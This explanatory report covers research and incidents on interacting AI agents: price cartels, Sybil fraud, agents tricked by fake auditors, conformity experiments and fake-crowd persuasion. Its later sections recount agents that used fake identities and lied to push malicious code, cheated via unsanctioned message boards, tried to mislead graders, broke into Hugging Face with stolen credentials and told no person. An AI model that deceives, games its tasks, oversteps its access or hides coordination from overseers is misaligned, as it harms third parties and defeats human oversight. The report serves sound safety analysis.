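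AI agents have colluded on prices in experiments. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) cites earlier studies in which simpler learning programs settled on prices above the competitive level without exchanging a message. It also cites Vending-Bench Arena, a contest between AI-run vending businesses, in which leading language models formed price cartels in practice without being told to.

Karten and colleagues simulated a market in which five firms, all run by the same model, sold one product for a year. Each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. With Gemini 3 Flash, the firms undercut each other until 87% of them were bankrupt, and with GPT-5.4, 67% went bankrupt. Prices still ended at more than three times the cost of supply, because the survivors had little competition left. The firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived, at prices of about 1.9 times cost, which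 Karten and colleagues describe as a viable balance, though with thin margins. We cannot tell from the price alone whether the firms were colluding. Each result comes from only three runs.

An agent may also make trades that lose clients money when another trader asks it to. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), another bank, labelled UBS, sent messages asking a simulated trading agent to trade in a particular direction. Clients with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price reaches a set limit, lost money if the trades triggered those orders. The agent made the requested trade 5% of the time when the requests were neutral and 33% of the time when they were worded around blame. Clients' simulated losses over ten runs rose from $0.76 million to $2.81 million. The study counted any trade in the requested direction, so the count may have included some that the agent would have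 made anyway. That would not explain the difference between the two wordings, because the trading instructions were otherwise the same.

### Fraud by groups of agents

Karten and colleagues also simulated a used-car market with 12 buyers and 12 sellers, where some of the sellers were Sybil accounts, fake identities run by a single fraudster. Each fake seller had its own writing style and advertised bad cars as good ones. When an account's rating dropped too low, the fraudster replaced it with a new one that had a fresh rating.

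With three fake sellers, less than 5% of the buyers' money went to the fraudster. With nine, the share was 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model, which is far less than if buyers had chosen at random. Buyers protected themselves partly by making fewer bids, about six per round instead of ten, so they also missed purchases they might otherwise have made. Honest sellers had near-perfect ratings and fake ones had much lower ratings, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Telling buyers to check prices and ratings more sceptically reduced the fraudster's income by about 30% in a market with six fake sellers.

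Fake accounts can also defeat an agent that tries to check a story with a second source, because the attacker can control that source too. On its internal platform of more than 100 agents, Microsoft Research set up three agents with official-sounding names and had all three contact each victim about the same invented audit. Each named the other two as independent auditors who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One heard from all three within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had been messaging privately and summaries of those conversations. Another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions.

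In both experiments, one party controlled all the dishonest agents. The experiments show that a fraudster can use agents as a team, but not that agents with separate operators would decide to commit fraud together.

### How much real money has been lost?

Almost all the losses above are simulated. The scams on Moltbook may have reached agents with real wallets, but researchers counted the posts, not the victims. Huang and colleagues describe one case with real goods, in which Wall Street Journal reporters persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to give away snacks and accept deals at a loss, partly by showing it forged documents. However, the agent was deceived by humans rather than by other agents, and the sums were presumably small.

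In Anthropic's Project Deal, which involved no fraud, agents representing 69 employees made 186 deals with each other for real goods, worth just over $4,000 in total. In parallel runs without actual exchanges, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer agreed to pay $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

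The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one run and Opus in another, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. If people can't tell when their agent has made a bad deal with an honest agent, they may not notice some frauds either. A lack of complaints would therefore be poor evidence that agents are rarely cheated.

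## Do agents change each other's beliefs, and ours?

Agents can mislead each other without any fraud, just by agreeing. In experiments, groups of agents settle on conventions that nobody chose for them, and single agents sometimes drop a correct answer when several others state a wrong one. Much of this change lasts only while the agents can see the others' answers, though a group can stay stuck in a position its members would not have reached alone. There is less evidence about people. One chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks barely changed those views, but that experiment did not include many agents that all seemed to agree.

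### Agreeing on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether agents develop conventions when nobody asks them to. They had groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model, play the naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents picked one of ten letters without seeing each other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see the choices and scores from its last five interactions. The researchers prompted each agent to collect as many points as possible and did not mention a wider group.

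The groups still ended up using a single letter with each of the four models tested. In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent kept its letter after a match 99% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97% of the time, so the more common letter became steadily easier to match.

The groups also developed preferences that their members did not have at the start. With no memory, Llama 3.1 chose M over Q in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with chance. But all 40 groups of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. The preference appeared only once agents had some history. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed first with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. A developer who tested a single agent with an empty memory would not have found this bias.

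The evidence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker. Its groups chose the same letter in 26 of 40 runs, and 40 flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. But a later paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), supports the general finding. It reports that interaction can strengthen a bias that single agents already have, create a new one, or override the model's preference.

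### How few agents can overturn a convention?

Flint Ashery and colleagues then introduced committed agents, which always chose the other letter. The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that made the whole group switch.

| Model | Group size | To overturn the favoured letter | To overturn the other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
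| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold of zero means that groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q on their own. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25%. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, in which the agents had a shorter memory than the other models did, so the set-up may explain part of the difference between models.

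The number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention depends on who they talk to. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated the game on networks where each agent could interact only with its neighbours. They used response probabilities from four older models, including GPT-4o, rather than running a model for every move. The agents chose between two words, such as "he" and "she". On a network where a few agents (hubs) had far more contacts than the rest, a median of 3% of agents could overturn a convention if they occupied the hubs, compared with 16% if they were in random positions and 35% if they had the fewest contacts.

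A filter for hostile messages would not catch this, because the committed agents only repeat an ordinary word. On Moltbook, where one person could register thousands of accounts, an attacker could easily have reached these numbers. But the thresholds probably do not carry over to such a forum. The game rewards agents for matching each other and gives them many exchanges to do so, whereas Moltbook's agents seldom replied to one another.

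### Giving up a correct answer

The naming game has no right answer, so an agent that switches letters has not made a mistake. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch studied a more worrying case, in which the rest of the group is wrong. He asked people which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time.

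In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models a text version of Asch's conformity task and eight sets of science and logic questions. Each model also saw answers from seven other participants, who all gave the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when prompted to reason first. The rate rose to 17.4% when the other participants were labelled as AI assistants like the model itself. This could matter wherever agents come to see themselves as a group, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they began to call themselves "the swarm".

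In Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. An ally from the majority's own group made little difference to the models Soffer and colleagues tested. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the ally did not, the ally raised the error rate from 16.7% to 21.4%. One honest agent among several misled ones may therefore do little good.

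The newest models conform too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose between two words, first alone and then after seeing what other participants had supposedly chosen. When the model had used both words itself and ten participants all picked the one it used less often, it chose that word 49 percentage points more often than it had alone. The increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single participant produced an increase of 22 points, and going from five to ten added little.

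These shifts are less alarming than they look, because both words fitted the sentence and following the others did no harm. When the participants chose a word that gave the sentence a very different meaning, the models almost never followed. So a crowd of agents probably can't make a current model accept something absurd just by repeating it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that an attacker could do so through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

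An agent that gives in to others may only be going along with them, without changing its belief. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four fairly small models questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to work out "Spain", which nobody mentions. After three scripted agents all answered "Rome", between 8% and 90% of the tested agents gave in, depending on the model.

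Ni and Zou decoded each model's internal activity at the moment it gave the wrong answer. In three of the four models, the original country or other missing link was still present 22 to 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated one. In the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's own earlier answer. A model that represents "Spain" does not necessarily believe that the answer is Madrid. But the result suggests that a unanimous vote among agents can overstate how far they agree, which is a problem for anyone using several agents to check each other.

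Hiding the earlier answer also raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in from 8% to 89%, so being able to see its first answer strongly protected that model.

### What lasts after the conversation?

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou started a new session for every trial, so any influence from the other participants ended with that session. The influence lasts longer when an agent saves the resulting opinion. In the AgentWorm tests, a hostile message in an agent's startup file survived every restart, and an opinion saved there presumably would too.

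A group can even hold on to a position when none of its members remembers anything. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents that each supported one of two opposing views. They repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the others' current views and asked which one it supported. Across nine models and 100 pairs of views, an agent's probability of choosing view A nearly always fitted one formula:

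P = ½ × [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of the majority's influence, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so P lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that β is 2 and the model leans slightly towards A, with h at 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If 90% of the group supports B, the agent chooses A only 6% of the time. That is less than the 10% who support A, so B's majority grows and the group gets stuck on B, even though the model leans towards A. With a stronger leaning of 0.4, an agent facing the same majority would choose A 17% of the time, so A would gain ground and the group would eventually return to it.

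De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that was considering how to classify gender. The group changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. Groups of Gemma agents could get stuck on a new view in this way for more than 60% of the pairs of views, compared with about 60% for the Gemini model tested and 30% for ChatGPT.

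The researchers call such a group misaligned, meaning only that it holds the opposite view from the one it would reach after an even start. The view need not be harmful. The agents also saw no arguments or facts, and these would give real agents other reasons to change sides.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) cites an earlier study by De Marzo, Castellano and García, in which the largest group that could reach agreement was about 50 agents for Llama 3 70B and at least 1,000 for more capable models.

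The most lasting changes in agents' beliefs would come through training. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn that agents could flood the web with invented conversations, which developers might then use as training data. Every agent running on the resulting model would start out with the changed beliefs, without having read a hostile message. The posts that urged Moltbook's agents to "awaken" could in principle have this effect even if no agent there paid attention to them. The researchers do not estimate how much invented text this would take, or how much developers would filter out.

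### Could agents fake a majority?

Schroeder and colleagues worry mainly about the effect on people. Their article in *Science* describes how one party could run thousands of Sybil accounts that behave like different individuals. Older bots were easy to spot because they repeated the same text. AI agents could each have their own style and history, take part in a community for months, and adjust their messages to whatever gets a response. Readers might then conclude that most people around them hold a certain view.

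The deception works because independent opinions are much stronger evidence than copies of one opinion. Suppose you have no idea whether a claim is true, and five strangers who are each right 70% of the time all tell you it is. If they reached their views separately, the claim is about 99% likely to be true. If one person runs all five accounts, they count as one opinion at most, so the probability is no higher than 70%.

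The article is an expert warning, not an experiment, and its authors concede that earlier campaigns achieved little. In Russia's operation on Twitter before the 2016 US election, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that the need for human workers limited the campaign, and that AI removes this limit. That is plausible for the volume and quality of the messages, but it is less clear that agents could reach people who ignored the earlier ones.

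### The reviewer who did not exist

In July 2026, an AI agent tried something similar on a very small scale during a cybersecurity challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Its *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 10 of the 122 runs.

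In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the change. When another user called the code malicious, the agent denied it. It then replaced the harmful part with a new version and claimed to have corrected an innocent mistake.

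The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. We don't know whether the other user's public objection influenced the decision, but Asch's result suggests that one dissenter can make a fake consensus much less convincing to people.

Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the agent did so because it kept looking for ways to complete a very hard task, which faulty instructions made look impossible in some runs. When AISI published the report, it could not yet tell how far the agent believed it was in a simulation. In written reasoning that iTnews quotes from AISI's technical report, the agent considered whether its environment was real.

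### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

AI can persuade people who talk with it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But the participants had agreed to take part in a survey experiment, and people rarely ask a chatbot to change their political views.

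Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states, who spent four weeks getting familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the normal version, and some of these people finished with one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

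The covert arguments moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 1-point estimate has a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small shift from the covert arguments, about a tenth as large as the shift from the open conversation.

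The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to argue for basic income. It mentioned the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But this explains only part of the difference. Among users who got a covert argument because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was still just a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open ones.

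The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, which favoured it in the comparison. In a side experiment, a chatbot that praised social media shifted users' opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks. The effect of the covert arguments about basic income may have faded in the same way before the final survey. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

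### Why a crowd could have a different effect

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users talked to a single AI, which they always knew was an AI, and were given no false impression of what other people thought. Fake crowds are meant to create that false impression. In a statement published by City St George's, the London university where he works, Baronchelli describes the danger as a shift "from persuasion to the manipulation of perceived social norms". Someone might stop voicing an opinion they still hold because everyone else seems to disagree, and a survey of private opinions about basic income would not detect this change.

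An agent with its own forum account can also start a discussion, and another agent can agree with it. The covert chatbot could argue its case only when a user brought up a related subject.

On the other hand, most forum posts are short, like the covert arguments that had so little effect, and readers can scroll past them. Opinions on basic income are also less fixed than those on most political issues, so a campaign on a more divisive subject might achieve even less. To settle the matter, researchers would need to vary how many participants in a discussion are agents with a shared goal, then measure both what the human participants think and what they believe others think. Asch's experiments suggest that apparent majorities can have a large effect, but his subjects judged the length of lines in a room full of people, whereas forum users read strangers' political opinions on a screen.

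## What happens when agents open channels nobody planned?

People set up Moltbook, the agent marketplaces and the office chats for agents to exchange messages. An unsanctioned channel is one that agents use for this although their developers neither planned nor permitted it. Two groups of OpenAI's agents opened such channels between May and July 2026, one on a small volunteer-run website and the other on an internal company server. Agents in each group used their channel to help each other cheat on their tasks. In July, about 700 agents also attacked another company, and apparently none of them tried to tell a person.

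### Shared answers on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for software developers that anyone could edit until September 2026. It had received only about 20 edits in ten years when agents began posting there on 24 May.

Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, a research group, and three colleagues found the posts in late August and published them on 4 September. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports about 18,000 posts between 11 May and 2 July, most of them on DseWiki and the rest on similar sites. The published data contain 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI agents turned an obscure German wiki into a message board* (2026). *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that people had written only 2,640 pages on DseWiki since 2001.

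The agents had to look up statistics on the web, such as US wages, and usually answered five questions in a row against the clock. OpenAI meant them to read the web but not write to it, yet they found a way to post. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and then a break of 43 minutes. Later questions allowed as little as 13 seconds, which is hardly enough to open a database. But later groups of agents received questions that earlier groups had already answered. One agent posted that the answer for Nevada was 20,369 and that the deadline was 17 seconds. Another then reported that it had given this answer "instantly".

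An agent that posted an answer had already used it, so the post could only help other agents. At first the agents mainly left lists of useful links. On 16 June they began to address each other directly, and about 13,000 edits followed within seven days, nearly 90% of all edits in the published data. The agents used more than 3,000 names, but one agent can invent several, so we can't tell from the names how many agents took part.

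### What it cost the people who ran the sites

A moderator noticed the posts in June and spent every evening for weeks deleting pages by hand. Cornelißen reports that, at the peak, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. Clearing all 4,584 pages at 100 pages a day would take more than six weeks, even if no new ones appeared. The agents also replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and each time somebody had to restore it.

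The agents adapted to the deletions. On 19 June one noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so it made a backup page with a name beginning "ZZZ" and told the others where to look. Some agents impersonated the site's moderators.

Helmut Leitner, who runs the wiki from Graz, Austria, ended open editing on 4 September after 25 years. Contributors now have to ask him for a password. Few people will miss open editing on a site this quiet, but the same defence would seriously harm Wikipedia, which depends on edits by strangers.

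On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the incident was not a successful hack, and that Wikimedia discovered it and had to deal with it, while OpenAI had reported nothing.

Among the smaller cases, Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites where agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and in the process left somebody's access key in a public log. Volunteers were still finding new sites almost a week after the first report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing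 rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

### Whose agents were they?

The first evidence pointed to OpenAI but didn't prove its involvement. About half of the accounts had names that referred to the company, but anyone can choose such a name. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), about 98.5% of the edits came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but many companies rent computers there. The timing was stronger evidence, because addresses on OpenAI's own network first visited the wiki on 21 June and the editing stopped the next day, apart from a little activity on 1 and 2 July.

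Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. The company classed the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system fails to follow human intentions. It said it had historically treated misalignment as a research question and written about it in research publications, whereas it had handled the July attack as a security incident and disclosed it quickly. On 16 September it published a voluntary framework for disclosing such behaviour, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on cases from the previous six months.

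It is less clear what OpenAI knew and when. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but the employees' complaint was about executives. According to Nolan, OpenAI didn't say in its first statement when it had learned of the posts. Calcalist noted that the company also didn't explain why it had discussed them publicly only after the Reuters report. The visits on 21 June suggest that somebody at the company knew by then, almost 11 weeks before the public did.

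### Twelve hundred agents on one server

The best account of the July incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data called a flag. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all got their software from the same server. One agent concluded that its task was impossible, realised that it could leave messages on that server, and asked for ideas.

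It posted this request on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

New agents didn't need an invitation to join the board, because those that got stuck searched the server for a way out and found the messages. One wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" The newcomers gave themselves names and often took up a job already in progress without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. The board therefore grew differently from the self-spreading messages in laboratory tests. Much of its growth came from OpenAI launching more agents on 10 and 11 July, and these agents could find the board on their own.

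The agents developed rules as they went along. Those with the same task formed teams, and an agent could post HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering with its work. This sometimes prevented accidents. But one agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody did.

In both incidents agents also worked around technical restrictions, and in July they tried to mislead the program that they thought would grade them.

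### A coordinator and its volunteers

About ten hours after the first message, a new agent introduced itself. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, so it could keep working longer. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over.

The new agent wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Its influence went further because many agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

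The agent's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Removing it would therefore probably not have stopped the group.

Some of the group's experiments were likely to make the agent running them fail its own task, but could teach the others about the grading. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. The recruiters could be pushy. When one agent that had promised to take part tried to postpone for two hours, another told it that it had nothing to lose, because it had already spoiled its chances, and that the result would save "hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that its gut feeling was against throwing away its remaining budget, but gave "continuity and fairness" as reasons to go ahead. It seems to have done so, although the investigators couldn't confirm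 this.

A second agent gave in despite having a very large budget left. It first worried about losing its chance, then decided: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A third volunteered for a test that might crash it and never posted again. The others warned each other not to repeat the experiment.

These exchanges resemble the experiments in which models conformed to a majority of other AI assistants. But the agents on the board also read arguments, and some were reasonable if the agent really had no chance of passing. So we can't tell how much of the effect came from group pressure.

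Much of the effort was also pointless. Within hours the agents had found a general way to produce the flags, but they believed that a grader would check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days discussing how to get past this check, which OpenAI hadn't set up.

### Who joined the attack, and who refused?

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and posted them on the board. The agents hoped to find clues on the company's servers about how ExploitGym graded them, and they broke in the next day. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. About 700 agents took part in total.

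Orders only partly explain why agents joined. An AI system sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. It found that 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help the others. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely. If the labels are roughly right, news of a promising opportunity did more to draw agents in than instructions did.

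Many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One called it outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Refusals were rare:

- One agent judged the activity to be malicious and decided to stay away from it.
- Another declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using credentials that it had no right to.
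- A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first one obeyed. The veto came from the agent that had found the stolen credentials.

The last case shows that one agent's objection could change what another did, at least on a minor point. No agent seems to have persuaded the group by objecting to the attack as a whole.

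The agents did even less to inform people. A search of about 1,300 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and thought, found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one. An agent that saw a private key in the logs did call for urgent containment, but it sent the warning to the board.

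Despite its own monitoring, OpenAI learned only about a week later that its agents were responsible, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI, a customer, had asked whether its own data were safe.

### How much could the investigators see?

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. These did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or a break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

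OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the company removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except where they say so in the report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their findings. Critics quoted by Nolan see this as a conflict of interest and want investigators whose access doesn't depend on the company.

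Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra says the investigators don't believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm that it didn't.

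The counts of agents and messages are probably about right. The investigators traced a random sample of messages to their senders and concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The figures for motives, and for how many agents considered alerting people, are much less firm because they depend on the AI's judgement.

For the wiki, by contrast, anyone can download the posts, but only OpenAI has the agents' reasoning. Von Arx and colleagues don't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

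### Impossible tasks, or a general tendency?

One explanation is that OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks after training them to work together. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. According to Forlini's summary of OpenAI's report, 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. By those figures, a hard task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as an easier one. Part of that difference may be because agents with easy tasks finished quickly and had no reason to look around.

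OpenAI also trains its agents to communicate with each other, and it reported that unintended communication rose sharply during training. One of its researchers suggested to the investigators that agents trained this way might have taken requests on the board as instructions. If that is right, developers could do a lot to prevent this by fixing broken tests and changing what they reward.

The other explanation is that capable agents tend to organise themselves wherever they can find each other. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, argues that agents will be more likely to create their own ways of communicating as they become more capable. *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (Morris, 2026) describes the July group as a "tribe" and argues that its shared norms, sacrifices and institutions make it more powerful than a swarm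 whose members only react to their neighbours. That description fits the messages well, but the agents learned to write from human text, so they might use the language of teams and loyalty whatever the cause of their behaviour. The investigators also warn that their AI assistants may have exaggerated how well coordinated the group was.

The best evidence that the agents tend to improvise message boards is that they did so repeatedly. OpenAI rebuilt the server on 6 July, which erased an earlier set of messages. The first agents in the new test started on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon some were exchanging messages again. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about these exchanges started the main board. OpenAI's researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues also note reports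 of similar boards among other companies' agents.

The two incidents are weaker evidence of a general tendency because they may not be independent. Von Arx and colleagues believe different groups of agents were involved, and OpenAI also treats the incidents as separate. But both groups came from the same developer and may have had similar training. Agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May and first communicated inside OpenAI on 12 May, so the incidents may well have a common cause, such as a new model or a change in training.

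The impossible-task explanation also fits the wiki. Most of the wiki's questions had answers that an agent could look up, but hardly any agent could do so within 13 seconds. In both incidents, then, agents faced tasks too hard to do alone within the limits, and other agents had something useful to offer.

Moltbook's agents could find each other easily too, yet they hardly ever replied to one another. They had no common task and little to gain from cooperating. Even in July, only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents launched, or at most 6%, used the board. The investigators don't report how many agents saw the messages and ignored them. Most of the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators came from a search for agents that had interacted with the board.

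The evidence therefore fits a narrower claim than Clark's: agents are likely to open channels when they share a place to write, have overlapping tasks, and can't succeed alone. A developer could test this by running the same model on solvable and unsolvable tasks with the same shared server, then repeating the test with a model that wasn't trained to cooperate. No such experiment seems to have been published.

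Cotra calls relying only on securing the test environment a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motives will find new gaps. Monitoring whole groups of agents might catch a board sooner, but it wouldn't remove the motive. Fixing broken tests would help inside a laboratory, but operators often unknowingly give agents impossible tasks, such as booking a table at a full restaurant. These agents usually have less time and money than the ones in July did, but they can use the whole internet to find each other.

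## Can anyone tell which agent is speaking, and for whom?

Usually not, as of late 2026. DseWiki's owner, for example, had no way to check the account names that pointed to OpenAI. Someone who gets a message from an unknown account may want to know four things:

- whether the sender is an agent or a person
- whether it is the same agent as before
- who its operator is
- what the operator has allowed it to do

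A recipient doesn't always need all four answers. A forum that wants to keep out a spammer only has to recognise the spammer when it comes back, while a shop needs to know what a customer's agent may spend. As Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, an agent can prove that it has permission without revealing who gave it.

### What it costs to outvote everyone

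Votes, reviews and ratings depend on each account representing a separate participant, which isn't true of Sybil accounts. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one party runs four accounts and uses three of them to report good experiences with the fourth.

If 1,000 honest participants all vote against a fraudulent seller, an attacker needs 1,001 accounts to outvote them. Those accounts would cost $10.01 at one cent each, or $10,010 at $10 each. Both prices are assumptions, but the lower one is probably more realistic on a forum where a script can register accounts.

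The attack usually costs less than this, because most members of a forum don't vote. If only 50 of the 1,000 do, the attacker needs 51 accounts, which cost 51 cents at one cent each or $510 at $10 each. The attacker can also reuse the accounts unless somebody finds and bans them. Over 100 votes, 1,001 accounts at $10 each cost about $100 per vote. A high price also hurts the 1,000 honest participants, who would have to pay $10,000 in total to join.

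Reviews are just as easy to rig. A seller with 20 honest reviews that average two stars needs 100 fake five-star reviews to raise the average to 4.5. The fake reviews would cost $1 at the lower price and $1,000 at the higher one.

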